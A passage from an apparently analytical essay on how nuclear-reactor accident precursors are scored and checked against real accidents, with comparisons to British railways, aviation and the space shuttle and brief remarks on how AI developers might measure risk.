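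The Bayesian method fixes the counting, but the answer can depend heavily on the starting distributions, and the choice of those is largely subjective when there is only one event to go on. If the inexperienced analyst had chosen Gamma(1, 20 years), which has the same mean of 0.05, the near miss would have raised the estimated accident rate to 0.0087 instead of 0.0124.

### When frequent events and weak barriers go together

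The example also treats λ and p as unrelated, but a badly run site may have both more initiating events and worse barriers. Suppose that 80% of sites are well run, with 0.02 events a year and a barrier that fails 5% of the time. The other 20% are badly run, with 0.17 events a year and a barrier that fails 30% of the time. Across all sites, λ still averages 0.05 and p still averages 0.1.

Multiplying those averages gives an accident rate of 0.005 a year, as before. The true average rate is 0.011, because the sites with the most events also have the barriers most likely to fail. If a site of unknown type has one event in a year and its barrier holds, the probability that the site is careless rises from 20% to 57%. Its estimated barrier failure probability rises from 0.10 to 0.19, even though the barrier worked.

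*Is Core Damage Frequency and Informative Risk Metric?* (2021) makes a similar criticism of reactor risk models in general. It argues that calculated core-damage rates are too low because they cannot account for dependence between a plant's protections and the initiating events that test them. Summing the scores causes the opposite error, an overcount. An analyst who makes both errors cannot assume that they cancel, because the overcount depends on the number of barriers and the undercount depends on how strongly barrier failures are linked to the initiating events.

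### Six assumptions

Summing scores and Bayesian updating both depend on the following assumptions. Whether AI systems meet them is a separate matter.

1. Analysts can list the paths to an accident. Wheatley and colleagues, one of whom worked at the Leibstadt plant in Switzerland, report that its risk model has more than 200 initiating events, 309 event trees and 21,730 basic events, such as a component failing or a person making a mistake. Even a model that large can be incomplete, as Lewis and colleagues warned, and an event on a missing path gets no score, however close it came to disaster.

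2. Analysts know how often each barrier fails. In 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama damaged control cables and disabled much of the cooling equipment. Minarick and Kukielka gave the fire a score of 0.39. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, put it below 0.004, about a hundred times lower. Much of the gap came from one branch. Minarick and Kukielka treated the high-pressure water supply as certain to fail, while the institute gave it a 5% chance of failing because the crew had other pumps. Basin and colleagues thought those pumps could probably have supplied enough water.

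3. The model includes dependence, both among barriers and between barriers and initiating events. *Generic and adaptive probabilistic safety assessment models* allows for causes that reach across different safety systems, such as poor procedures or a weak safety culture, and assumes that they account for between 0.02% and 2% of a system's failures.

4. People report the events. If half the precursors go unreported, the sum of scores may be half what it should be. Corcoran (2004), in *Defining and Analyzing Precursors*, asks how often Concorde took off with debris on the runway before the fatal crash without anyone recording it. Voluntary reporting creates a further problem. US pilots who report their own mistakes to a confidential national system get partial protection from penalties, so the number of reports depends partly on incentives. Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*,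 warns that changes in that number are not a reliable sign of changes in safety.

5. Analysts can count the exposure, and it matches the events. Minarick and Kukielka divided feedwater failures by the operating years of all reactors, including types without that system, which made the failures look rarer. The industry institute later calculated that their core-damage rate was thirty times too high. A letter from the NRC (1983) explains that the institute had included reactor-years up to 1982 but left out the precursors from 1979 onwards. More exposure with no more events will always produce a lower rate.

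6. The system stays comparable over time and from place to place. The institute had also given credit for repairs and new procedures introduced after Three Mile Island. That is reasonable for predicting the future, but it answers a different question from how dangerous the reactors had been. Plants differ too: Basin and colleagues cite estimates of backup feedwater reliability that varied by up to a factor of 100 between plants. Wheatley and colleagues still defend pooling, because most reactors belong to one generation, come from a few suppliers and face similar hazards.

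The usual formulas also assume that precursors form a Poisson process, meaning that they arrive independently and at a constant average rate. Basin and colleagues report that the original study found no conclusive evidence for or against this. They noted that machines often fail more when they are new or worn out, so a constant rate may be too high for plants in mid-life and too low for new or old ones.

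### Catastrophes that leave no one to count them

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that people who estimate extinction-level risks from the past will underestimate them, because only survivors can look back. Suppose that 50 of 100 inhabited planets suffer a huge impact and that life survives on five of those 50. Of the 55 planets with survivors, only five have an impact in their history, so the survivors would put the risk at 9% when it was 50%.

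This does not matter at SB 53's 50-casualty threshold, since almost everyone would survive such an event and could count it. It also matters less for near misses than for catastrophes, since people survive near misses and can report them.

Suppose an accident would kill everyone who might record it. Survivors would then find no accidents in their history whether the barrier was strong or weak, so the absence of accidents is no evidence of the barrier's strength. In the earlier example of the inexperienced analyst with one near miss in one year, correcting for this raises the estimated accident rate only from 0.0124 to 0.0127.

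Over a long record the correction becomes large. Suppose events are known to occur 0.05 times a year, and in 1,000 years there have been 50 events and no accident. Ordinary updating would cut the barrier's estimated failure probability from 0.1 to 0.017, but the corrected estimate falls only to about 0.065. It falls less because survivors would expect about 50 near misses in their history if their barrier were perfect and about 45 if it failed one time in ten, so a count of 50 is only weak evidence of which barrier they had.

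Not everyone accepts that survivors should make this correction. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad and survives because every shot misses. The prisoner could not have observed any other result, but still has good reason to suspect that the marksmen meant to miss. If that reasoning is sound, survival is evidence that the barrier is strong, and the ordinary update needs no correction.

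## What five decades of reactor precursors foresaw and missed

Precursor scores for American reactors go back to events of 1969, far enough back to compare them with later events. The scores do poorly in an early case. Eighteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, another plant had an event much like it, but that event has one of the lowest scores among the serious near misses of its time.

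### A stuck valve at Davis-Besse

On 24 September 1977 a false signal at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio closed a feedwater valve, and the water level in one steam generator fell. A relief valve on the reactor's cooling system opened nine times in quick succession and then stuck open. The reactor shut down without damage to the core.

The NRC lists every event since 1969 that scored at least one in 1,000, except the Three Mile Island accident. The stuck-valve event at Davis-Besse scored exactly one in 1,000. Of the 36 listed events that came before Three Mile Island, 29 scored higher than Davis-Besse and six tied with it. A regulator working down the list from the top in early 1979 would have reached Davis-Besse last or close to last. Nobody had the list then, because work on precursors began only after the accident, but its ranking would have been little help.

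One accident makes a score of one in 1,000 look low, though it can't prove the score wrong. If relief valves had stuck open this way ten times before 1979, and the score was right each time, the chance that any of the ten would end in core damage was about 1%. Three Mile Island was worse off than Davis-Besse because its main feedwater pumps had stopped altogether, so its score when the valve stuck would have been higher. Even so, a score near one in 1,000 makes sense only if a crew will almost always notice the leak or leave the emergency water running, and the crew at Three Mile Island did neither.

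Faulty instruments had already misled a crew at another plant. On 20 March 1978, a power supply for some of the control-room instruments failed at Rancho Seco in California. The plant lost its main feedwater and the reactor tripped. The faulty instruments showed plenty of water in the steam generator, so the operators were slow to open the emergency feedwater valves, and the steam generator boiled dry. This event scored 0.3, which is 300 times the score of the stuck valve.

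Three Mile Island combined the two problems a year later, when a valve stuck open and the crew held back water because of false readings. The scores drew attention to one of these problems. But analysts look for overlapping faults only within a single plant, so the method would not have linked a valve in Ohio to an instrument panel in California, though someone who read both event reports might have.

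The list also includes an event at Three Mile Island's second reactor, the one that later melted. On 23 April 1978, eleven months before the accident, the reactor tripped and its steam relief valves failed to close properly for about four minutes. The cooling system lost pressure quickly enough to start the emergency water supply. The event scored six in 1,000, but it involved different valves from those in the accident, and 12 earlier events had higher scores. By the time of the accident, 26 reactors had at least one event on the list, so being on it did little to identify the reactor in most danger.

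Relief valves like the one that stuck at Three Mile Island caused trouble again at Crystal River in Florida in 1980, at Davis-Besse in 1985 and at Turkey Point in Florida in 1986. Crystal River was almost a repeat of the accident. An electrical fault opened the valve and left about 70% of one set of instruments dead or inaccurate. This time the operators left the emergency water on because they decided they knew too little to justify turning it off. The core stayed covered, though about 43,000 gallons spilled into the containment building. The event scored five in 1,000. Crews had learned from the Three Mile Island accident itself, because no one had scored its precursors in time.

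### Faults that went unnoticed for years

The most recent event on the list also happened at Davis-Besse, which appears on it seven times. In February 2002 the plant reported leaks from cracked nozzles in the lid of the reactor vessel, and corrosion had eaten into the lid. At the same time, debris could have blocked the sump from which emergency pumps draw water after a leak, and a design flaw might have kept the high-pressure pumps from running for long. Analysts scored the combination of faults at six in 1,000.

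*Status of the Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* (Reyes, 2005) reports that the NRC issued the final analysis in March 2005, three years after the discovery. That delay limits early warning, but the time before the discovery is a harder problem. Until someone looked at the lid, the corrosion added nothing to any total of scores, so the plant appeared safer than it was.

Hidden faults of this sort are common. Reyes reports that half of the equipment faults that became precursors between 1997 and 2004 had begun before 1997, and 45% had begun before 1993. Some were as old as the plant. At Point Beach in Wisconsin, a single cause could have disabled all the backup feedwater pumps ever since the plant was built. The problem was not found until 2001, and the NRC scored it at seven in 10,000. At D.C. Cook in Michigan, another flaw dating from construction meant that a burst steam or water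 pipe could have wrecked nearby safety equipment.

In its usual annual total, the NRC counts a fault once, in the year it was discovered. It also calculates a second total that counts the fault in every year it existed. A fault at one Point Beach reactor scored seven in 10,000 for each of the nine years from 1993 to 2001, which adds up to about six in 1,000, as much as the corroded lid at Davis-Besse. Across the industry, faults at the four Point Beach and D.C. Cook reactors made up 47% of the second total for 1993 to 2004, three events with scores above one in 1,000 made up 27%, and the other 156 precursors made up 26%.

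Reyes warns against reading trends from the second total, because each discovery can raise the figures for earlier years. The latest year will usually look safest, since people have had the least time to find its faults. AI developers would have the same problem. If testers found in December that a model released in March could help with a dangerous task, the developer would have to raise its risk figure for every month in between, and the December figure would still omit anything the testers had not yet found.

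### Precursors on paths that no one had drawn

The causes on the NRC's list are varied and often odd. At Brunswick in North Carolina in 1981, a build-up of oyster shells led to the loss of the only heat exchanger cooling the shut-down reactor while the other was out for maintenance. The event scored seven in 1,000. At Hatch in Georgia in 1985, water from an air-conditioning vent ran onto a control panel, which made a relief valve open four times and finally stick. The water also disabled an emergency pump when a second pump was already out for maintenance.

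Few analysts would have thought to draw those paths in advance. Reyes reports that about 26% of the precursors from 1993 to 2004 (roughly 42 of 163) involved a starting event or a type of failure that the plant's own risk study had not explicitly modelled. This supports studying precursors, because they showed analysts what their models had left out. It is also a reason for caution about the scores. After decades of work on a handful of reactor designs, the models still missed about a quarter of these events, so models of a newer technology will probably miss more.

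Reyes adds that an omission does not always need correcting, since some of the missing paths may contribute little risk.

### Comparing total scores with accidents

Since the total of a set of accurate scores is the number of accidents to expect, the NRC's list allows a rough check.

| Period | Listed near misses | Total of scores | Core-damage accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969–1979 | 41 | 1.00 | 1 |
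| 1980 to mid-2024 | 16 | 0.06 | 0 |

The match looks excellent, but it is weak evidence that the scores are right.

One reason is that analysts scored the events of the 1970s after the accident, using failure probabilities that partly came from it. The scores have also changed. Minarick and Kukielka put 52 events at or above one in 1,000, including the accident, and the NRC now lists 41, excluding it. A fair test of prediction would need scores fixed beforehand.

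The first total, 1.0 for 1969 to 1979, also depends heavily on two events. Rancho Seco accounts for 0.3, and the 1975 fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama accounts for 0.4. An engineer using a candle to check for air leaks where cables ran through a wall set the sealing material alight. One of the two affected reactors lost all its emergency core cooling, and its operators lost the instruments that measured power in the core. They cooled the core by opening relief valves remotely and adding water with pumps meant for other jobs. The total falls to 0.6 with the industry institute's much lower score for the fire, and to 0.3 if both events are left out.

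By the usual 95% standard, one observed accident is also compatible with anything from 0.025 to 5.6 expected accidents. The scores could have been forty times too high or more than five times too low and still have passed the check. The preface to Minarick and Kukielka's study asks whether anyone could say that accidents like Three Mile Island were then happening once every four years or once every 100.

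The years since 1980 provide even less evidence about the scores' accuracy. If every score in that period were ten times too low, the true expected number of accidents would be 0.6, and there would still have been a 54% chance of no accident. An accident-free record would be surprising, with a probability of 5%, only if the scores were about fifty times too low. The record also provides no way to tell whether the scores are too high.

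The cut-off at one in 1,000 also excludes lesser precursors. Sattison's counts for 1984 to 1997 include 86 that scored between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. Together they would add between 0.009 and 0.086 to the second total, which could more than double it. Double counting of failures, by contrast, raises both totals above the true number of accidents to expect.

The check is still worth making because the method could have failed it. If the scores since 1980 had added up to ten and no accident had occurred, there would have been strong reason to doubt the method. An AI programme would need many years and many scored events before it could pass even this test, and a period without catastrophe would not show that its scores were accurate.

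### Trends and changing rules

The totals in the table fall steeply after 1979, and so do Sattison's figures for core-damage rates. The estimated rate fell roughly fourteenfold, from 2.3 per 1,000 reactor-years for 1969 to 1979 to 0.16 for 1980 and 1981. Three events account for much of the difference. Without the Three Mile Island accident, Browns Ferry and Rancho Seco, the listed events of the 1970s imply a rate of about 0.7 accidents per 1,000 reactor-years, and the drop is a little over fourfold.

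Some of this improvement was probably real. Plants made equipment more reliable and added protective features after the accident, and later precursors less often involved several linked failures. But the follow-up to Minarick and Kukielka's study could not show that every apparent decrease was statistically significant.

Later precursor counts changed partly because the rules for counting changed. Travers (1998), in *Status Report on Accident Sequence Precursor Program and Related Initiatives*, reported five precursors for 1997, the fewest in any year since 1970. The number rose again from 2000, and Reyes describes an attempt to explain the increase. Analysts had begun to examine every equipment fault, including those that mattered only in a fire, flood, earthquake or tornado, and to include serious inspection findings that never appeared in an event report. These changes added 23 precursors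 that the older rules would have missed.

A statistically significant increase remained after the analysts removed those 23, but it disappeared once they also removed losses of outside power and cracked control-rod housings. The power losses included the blackout of 14 August 2003, which cut outside power to nine plants in the north-eastern United States and produced eight precursors in one afternoon. These two groups explained the remaining increase, but both were real hazards, so the increase was not harmless.

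NRC analysts think the precursor counts from the 1970s and 1980s are too low, because screeners then usually passed over the failure of one piece of equipment if its duplicate still worked. Analysts now know that such a failure can qualify as a precursor. The simplified calculations of that time may also have made some scores too high. Screening is still strict under the modern rules. The Union of Concerned Scientists found that only 17 of 458 candidates became precursors in fiscal year 2013.

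Hunter counted 74 precursors for 2015 to 2024, the lowest total for any ten-year period in the programme. An earlier NRC annual report gave a ten-year total of 138. Two of the 74, both losses of outside power, account for about 65% of the group's total risk. Annual precursor counts therefore mostly reflect events that contribute little risk.

Neither the number of precursors nor their total risk shows a statistically significant trend over those ten years. Hunter tested nine groupings of precursors and found a trend in only one, a decrease at boiling-water reactors that was right at the 5% threshold. Nine independent tests would produce at least one such result by chance 37% of the time. The chance is lower here because the groupings overlap, but one borderline result out of nine is still weak evidence of a trend.

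Hunter takes the absence of any significant increase as a sign that plants' efforts to manage risk are working, but with counts this small, that absence is weak evidence. If precursors rose from 32 in the first five years to 42 in the next five, an increase of nearly a third, chance alone could easily explain it. A real problem might be emerging with diesel generators. They accounted for 16 precursors from 2022 to 2024, equal to the highest three-year count on record, yet the ten-year test shows no significant trend.

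Over the whole period from 1969 to 2023, the decline in precursors is too large for chance to explain, and the NRC concludes that American plants have become much safer. But it cautions that precursor data "alone should only be one input" to judging safety trends. AI testers who wanted to compare years would at least have to apply one set of rules to all their findings first, as the NRC's analysts did when they removed the 23.

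### Fires, floods and earthquakes

For most of the programme's history, the models covered only events that began with a fault inside the plant's systems. Analysts took account of a fire, flood or earthquake only if it tripped a reactor or if the broken equipment was there to protect against that hazard. If a pump failed in June and was repaired in July, they did not raise the failure's score for the chance of an earthquake in between.

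The NRC finished adding earthquakes to all its plant models in December 2017 and added high winds in 2020. As of 2024, most of the models did not include fires or internal floods, although the highest-scoring near miss on the list was a fire. Where a model lacks a hazard, the analyst looks through the plant's own studies and judges whether that hazard might push the event over the threshold. The NRC does not expect this to produce an exact number.

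These hazards are not negligible. Five of the 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024 had natural causes, mostly hurricanes and high winds. In 2005 the NRC was examining a case at the Kewaunee plant in Wisconsin in which flooding could have disabled safety equipment, and expected it might score above one in 10,000.

The accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan showed how much such an omission can matter. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off the plant's outside power, and then a tsunami flooded most of its backup diesel generators. Three reactor cores melted. A model with an accurate failure rate for each generator might still have missed this accident, because a single wave disabled generators that the model treated as backups for one another.

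A failed component's precursor score reveals little about hazards that would have destroyed the component anyway. If a tsunami would flood every diesel generator at a plant, a generator that was already broken makes no difference in a tsunami, so adding tsunamis to the model hardly changes the score for that failure. NRC analysts reason the same way about fires. If a fire would have destroyed a pump in any case, it adds nothing to the score for the pump's earlier failure. A plant's operators could therefore score decades of diesel failures correctly and learn nothing about the tsunami risk. Only a smaller flood or a study of the coastline would reveal it.

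*Generic and adaptive probabilistic safety assessment models*, from a group at ETH Zurich, scores an external event by its effects inside the plant. For example, it treats an earthquake that breaks a small pipe and disables the diesel generators as a small leak combined with a diesel failure. This works only for an earthquake that has already happened.

The worldwide record suggests how large the gap might be. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) counts three to five core-damage events in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years, depending on whether the three melted cores at Fukushima count as one event or three. That is one event every 2,000 to 5,000 reactor-years. The ETH models, which cover only internal events, give averages of about one every 26,000 reactor-years for one common type of reactor and one every 34,000 for the other. The observed rate is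 five to 17 times higher than these averages.

Omitted hazards explain only part of the difference. The worldwide count includes Chernobyl, whose reactor type neither model describes, and many early plants that lacked later improvements. With so few accidents, chance could also explain much of the difference. But a tsunami caused one of the three accidents, or three of the five if each damaged reactor is counted separately, and a model limited to internal events would have assigned it no probability.

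### Databases kept outside the regulator

Some researchers have counted accidents by their cost instead of using plant models. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* uses energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool's list of 99 events between 1952 and 2009 that killed someone or caused more than $50,000 in property damage. It finds that events costing more than $1 billion occurred about a hundred times as often as risk models predicted.

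*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) extends the approach to 1950–2014. The researchers searched for sentences that paired words such as "nuclear power" with words such as "meltdown" or "leak". They added $6 million to an event's cost for each death. *Dragon kings* are disasters too large to fit even a pattern in which large disasters are fairly common.

*Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) tests for such outliers. It estimates that the Fukushima disaster will cost $170 billion and concludes that the largest nuclear accidents are dragon kings. The pattern is extreme even without that label, because a tail exponent of 0.4 means that an accident ten times as costly is only about two and a half times as rare. One accident can then cost more than all the others combined, so an average from quiet decades is a poor guide to the next decade.

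These databases are useful because they do not depend on the NRC's event trees, but they measure an accident's cost, which can be high even if the core was never in danger and almost nothing for a serious precursor. In May 1974, for example, all three backup feedwater pumps at Turkey Point failed to start in a test, two of them because someone had over-tightened their packing. The event scored three in 100, but a search for expensive accidents would miss it. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* acknowledges that people report small events less often or do not notice them. The factor of a hundred is therefore a criticism of how risk models treat the worst accidents, and it does not show that individual precursor scores are a hundred times too low.

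The ETH group's own database comes closer to an independent check on the scores. The group planned to score about 1,000 events from around the world with the same two models, so that differences between countries' methods would not affect the ranking. In one example, a boiling-water reactor loses outside power when one of its two diesels has failed, and the model gives a score of 1.3 in 1,000. Several roughly similar events at other plants on the NRC's list have scores between one and six in 1,000.

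That is reassuring about the order of magnitude, but the two sets of scores share much of their evidence. The ETH models use American data on equipment failures, take some other inputs from the NRC's precursor studies, and follow the NRC's rules for crediting repairs. They also leave out shut-down reactors and rely on expert opinion where data are missing. If the American failure data were wrong, both sets of scores would be wrong and still agree.

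## Near misses as predictors in other industries and in experiments on judgement

Railways and airlines have had more accidents than nuclear plants, so they should offer a better test of whether precursors predict accidents. Britain's railways have the most useful data, because the industry has tracked both precursors and accidents since 1999.

### Weighted precursors on Britain's railways

RSSB, the rail industry's safety body, runs the tracking tool, the Precursor Indicator Model. RSSB's *Annual Safety Performance Report 2010/11* explains how it worked at the time. The model covered the ways a train can derail, catch fire or collide, and it sorted precursors into 45 detailed groups, such as broken rails and signallers' mistakes. Each month, analysts multiplied the number of events of each type by the average harm per event. They added up the results for the past 12 months, divided the total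 by the distance trains had run, and expressed it as an index, with March 2002 set at 100.

The figures for average harm come from a larger model of railway risk, which combines data on past accidents with fault trees and event trees. Collier's *Regional risk monitoring with the Precursor Indicator Model* says that ten major injuries count as much as one death. If a track fault leads to an accident once in 1,000 times, and the average accident does as much harm as two deaths, each such fault adds the equivalent of 0.002 deaths to the total.

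This weight combines a probability with a severity, whereas an NRC score is only a probability. Events of the same type also usually get the same weight, while NRC analysts model the circumstances of each event. The exceptions are staff errors and trains that pass red signals, which the railway ranks individually by what could have happened.

RSSB's figures allow a comparison with "potentially higher-risk" accidents, mainly derailments and collisions:

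| Year to March | Precursor index | Higher-risk accidents | Other train accidents | Others per higher-risk accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 100 | 70 | 1,528 | 22 |
| 2007 | 57.2 | 45 | 780 | 17 |
| 2008 | 54.0 | 44 | 739 | 17 |
| 2009 | 49.5 | 49 | 648 | 13 |
| 2010 | 44.0 | 42 | 539 | 13 |
| 2011 | 50.4 | 18 | 505 | 28 |

Between 2002 and 2010 the index fell by 56% and the number of higher-risk accidents by 40%. The next year the index rose by 15%, while these accidents fell by more than half to the lowest number on record. RSSB found the fall in accidents statistically significant and did not think changes in reporting explained it. It thought the index and the accidents moved in opposite directions partly because chance affects which precursors turn into accidents.

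Some of the rise in the index may not have been real either. One train operator had reported more defects, and RSSB could not yet tell whether the operator's trains had got worse or its reporting had improved. Analysts had also increased some of the weights, which raises the index even if the number of events stays the same.

The agreement up to 2010 is weak evidence that precursors predict accidents. The railway was replacing old carriages and fitting new safety equipment in those years, so almost any measure of danger would have fallen.

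Taig and Hunt (2012), in *Review of LU and RSSB Safety Risk Models*, checked the larger model that supplies the weights. It predicted 10.4 passenger deaths a year from all causes, including falls at stations, and the railway had averaged 6.8 over five years. Without train accidents, the prediction was about eight, which is close to the actual figure. But the precursor index is about train accidents, and five years of data barely test that part of the model. It predicted about 2.4 passenger deaths a year in train accidents. Taig and Hunt count none over the period, which seems to overlook one in the Grayrigg derailment of 2007. If the predicted deaths all came from a crash that kills 30 people every 12 or 13 years on average, about two-thirds of five-year periods would pass without one.

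More recent figures show how weighting can change the apparent trend. *ORR, RAIB, RSSB Annual Health and Safety Reports 2024/25*, a summary by the rail union RMT, says the number of trains passing red signals rose by 6% to 306 in 2024/25. But the regulator, ORR, reported in its *Annual report of health and safety on Britain's railways 2024 to 2025* that the risk from these events and from slippery rails had declined. In October 2024, a train could not stop on slippery rails near Talerddig in Wales and hit another head-on, killing a passenger.

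A worse collision followed at Elstow, near Bedford, on 19 June 2026. Railnews (2026) reports that a fault in one train's warning system applied the train's brakes, and the signal behind it turned red. White, in *Interim report released on Elstow train collision in Bedfordshire*, reports that the next train passed that signal at 58 mph and ran into the first. The driver died, and more than 160 of about 257 people on board were hurt. Investigators are still examining why the second train passed the signal.

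Neither collision proves that the falling risk figures were wrong, just as Three Mile Island could not prove that the score for Davis-Besse was wrong. But the Elstow collision happened because two ordinary precursors, a train fault and a passed signal, coincided. An index built from the average harm of each type of precursor can't be used to predict when two of them are about to coincide.

### Airlines, offshore wells and the space shuttle

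American aviation has a large collection of near-miss reports but no comparable index. Pilots and air traffic controllers send confidential reports to a national system managed by NASA, where former pilots and controllers sort them by importance to safety without calculating a probability. Because reporting is voluntary, the reports do not give a reliable rate per flight. Flight-data programmes, in which airlines search flight recordings for events such as an unusually fast approach, give a better measure of exposure because the airlines know how many flights they have checked.

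The reporting system has nonetheless identified a real danger in advance. Tamuz describes reports from skilled pilots who had almost lost control in the turbulent air behind a Boeing 757 while following at the prescribed distance. The warning did not reach the right people at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and several accidents happened before anyone acted.

Aviation incidents have been weaker statistical predictors. *Safety Data*, from an FAA study, finds "little or no statistical evidence" that incidents, inspection results or enforcement actions predict accidents on US domestic airlines or match individual carriers' accident rates. *Aviation Safety Data Accessibility Study Index* reports a consensus among researchers that even accident rates reveal little about differences between carriers, although accident and incident rates have both fallen markedly over time. A real link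 between incidents and accidents would be very hard to detect when each airline has hardly any accidents, so these findings do not rule one out. They do mean that a regulator could not use incident counts to identify the airline most likely to crash.

In offshore energy, the US Bureau of Transportation Statistics collects reports of equipment failures through a programme called SafeOCS. Its *Precursor Safety Data Publications* page lists annual reports on production safety systems and on well-control equipment, which keeps oil and gas from escaping during drilling. It also lists estimates of how many components are in service, which could serve as the exposure. Dividing failures by components gives a failure rate for each barrier, which is one input to an event tree but not the probability of a blowout. No recent title on the list indicates a comparison with later accidents.

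Both fatal space shuttle accidents had precursors. Hot gas had leaked past the rubber O-rings in the booster rockets on flights before Challenger was lost in 1986, and insulating foam had struck shuttles during launch before a foam strike led to the loss of Columbia in 2003. The exposure was easy to count because every launch was on record. Corcoran calls many of the earlier launches "secret" near misses because people did not recognise what they indicated.

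Shuttles can survive many foam strikes even if each strike carries a serious risk. Suppose foam hits the shuttle on 100 launches and never does serious damage. If each strike had a 3% chance of destroying the shuttle, there would still be about a 5% chance of a record that clean. The flight record alone could not rule out a risk that high, so engineers would have needed to test what foam could do to a wing.

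### Do minor events share causes with major ones?

Safety managers often assume that minor events and disasters have the same causes, so that reducing one will reduce the other. Tamuz traces part of this idea to Herbert Heinrich, whose 1931 work on industrial accidents contributed to a long-standing assumption among engineers that only chance separates a near accident from an accident. Corcoran proposes a pyramid with accidents at the top, near misses next, and minor rule-breaking at the bottom, where each level is about ten times as common as the one above it. Corcoran bases the factor of ten on "anecdotal experience".

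There is a good argument that incidents and accidents share causes. The National Academies describe an incident as a series of events that one more event might have turned into a disaster, so many incidents differ from accidents only in their consequences. The stuck valves at Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island fit this description well.

Near misses and accidents can share causes without occurring in a fixed ratio. If a barrier fails one time in ten, there will be nine near misses for every accident. If engineers improve the barrier so that it fails one time in 100, there will be 99 near misses for every accident, even though their causes are the same as before. A change in the number of initiating events alone would not alter the ratio.

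The number of trains passing red signals, for example, fell by 31% between 2001/02 and 2010/11, from 433 to 299. The number in the highest risk category fell by 87%, from 134 to 17, while the number in the lowest rose from 145 to 212. Risk fell mainly because of a system that automatically brakes trains at dangerous signals, which the railway finished installing in 2003. Drivers still made mistakes, but these were much less likely to end in a collision.

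The last column of the table, which ranges from 13 to 28, is also evidence against a fixed ratio. Many of the minor accidents have little to do with derailments or collisions between trains. Reports of objects thrown at trains fell by about 85% over the decade because vandalism declined and newer trains had laminated glass. Collisions with open doors fell from 54 to none as the railway retired old carriages. In RSSB's risk model, the higher-risk group accounts for about 94% of the harm from train accidents, although it made up only 3% of the accidents in 2010/11.

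Minor events can still turn into major ones. A train hitting an animal rarely hurts anyone on board, but in 1984 a train hit a stray cow at Polmont in Scotland and derailed, killing 13 passengers. It makes sense to count such events but give them a low weight.

Taig and Hunt report that London Underground removed non-fatal injuries from its risk model to concentrate on deaths, while supporters of Britain's national rail model argue that injuries provide an extra indication of the risk of death. Both positions are reasonable, but the second needs evidence that each type of injury is linked to the risk of death. A sprained ankle on a staircase is evidence about the risk of fatal falls but almost no evidence about the risk of collisions. Similarly, an AI developer that counted every successful attempt to get forbidden output from a model would mostly count trivial cases, and the total could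 fall even as the few dangerous cases became more common.

### How people judge a lucky escape

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University have studied near misses and found that people who learn that a risky choice ended well by luck often judge the risk to be lower and make the same choice again.

Some reduction in the estimated risk can be reasonable. In the earlier example of a barrier thought to fail one time in ten, a single success lowered the estimate only slightly, and halving it would take ten successes in a row. When the odds are already well known, the estimate should hardly change. If another car is crossing a junction one time in five, a driver who runs the red light there and gets through safely still faces a one-in-five risk the next time. People go wrong when they feel much safer after one escape, or when they forget that one barrier failed because they are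 looking at the one that held.

*Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) looked for a similar effect in US commercial aviation. Airlines became safer after their own accidents and those of other airlines, but near misses led to improvements only when the danger was obvious (Daily Universe, *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety*, 2016). For example, airlines responded to fires and to ice on the wings, which had caused accidents before, but paid less attention to an aircraft rolling on the runway when it should have been stopped (Claims Journal, *Airlines Aren't Learning Enough From Near Misses*, 2016).

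The researchers regard this as a gap in learning, and Madsen worries that near misses which seem benign "might be slipping through the cracks". But airlines may have ignored those events because they really were less dangerous. Deciding between these explanations requires an estimate of how likely each kind of event was to end in a crash, which is what a precursor score is meant to provide.

A written rule could correct some of these errors. Under the NRC's failure memory approach, the tenth stuck valve gets the same score as the first if the circumstances are the same, however well the earlier nine turned out. With fixed screening criteria, someone also has to review dull events that would otherwise be ignored.

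But to apply the rule, people have to estimate a failure probability for each remaining barrier. Corcoran notes that before Three Mile Island few reactor engineers, if any, would have believed that operators could miss the signs of a stuck-open relief valve, or would cut back the water while the reactor was losing coolant. If analysts had scored the 1977 Davis-Besse event in 1978, they might well have based their estimate of the crew's reliability on that belief. The score would have been very low, and it would have looked more objective than an engineer's opinion without being better informed. Engineers who thought foam was harmless would have produced equally low scores for foam strikes.

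Weighting events by past harm can also repeat the airlines' mistake, because types of event that have already hurt people get the most attention. ORR cautions that the railway's measures of harm and modelled risk are limited because they are "outcome-based". RSSB reduces the problem by searching for accidents abroad. For example, after a bus and a train collided at a level crossing in Hungary, analysts added that kind of accident to the British model. AI developers have no record of catastrophes elsewhere to draw on, so they would have to base more of their weights on judgement.

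### What the more useful schemes have in common

The schemes that reduced risk passed their findings to people who could act on them. The national aviation system could only advise the FAA, and the warnings about the Boeing 757 got lost. Tamuz contrasts this system with a programme at American Airlines, in which managers, the pilots' union and the FAA examined reports together. They could retrain a pilot, rewrite a confusing procedure or press for a change in regulations. In a single-airline scheme, however, a rare hazard may look like an isolated event until someone combines reports from several airlines.

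The railway also gets more from its precursors because it knows how far trains have run and sorts events by how dangerous they could have been. But RSSB figures in ORR's report show that operators had completed forms on the causes of only 404 of the 918 passed signals recorded between April 2021 and December 2024. Without the causes, an analyst can see that a type of event is becoming more common but not what to fix.

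Acting on near misses does not remove all the danger. After several deaths among track workers between 2019 and 2021, the railway cut back on work near moving trains with only a lookout for protection, and near misses involving track workers fell from 65 a year to 16. But Hines, in *Chief Inspector's review*, describes a later fatal incident at Radlett as evidence that planned protections are not always in place.

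The best schemes also predict events that are common enough to test the predictions. In 2010 London Underground's model estimated 1.88 passenger deaths a year at the platform edge. The network had already gone more than three years without one, and it then went another two. Taig and Hunt calculate that the chance of five such years was below 0.01% if the model was right, so they could conclude that its estimate was probably too high. Nobody could test a forecast of AI catastrophes that quickly, but developers could test forecasts of smaller failures, such as how often an attack that gets past one safeguard also gets past the next.

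## What a dangerous-capability test measures

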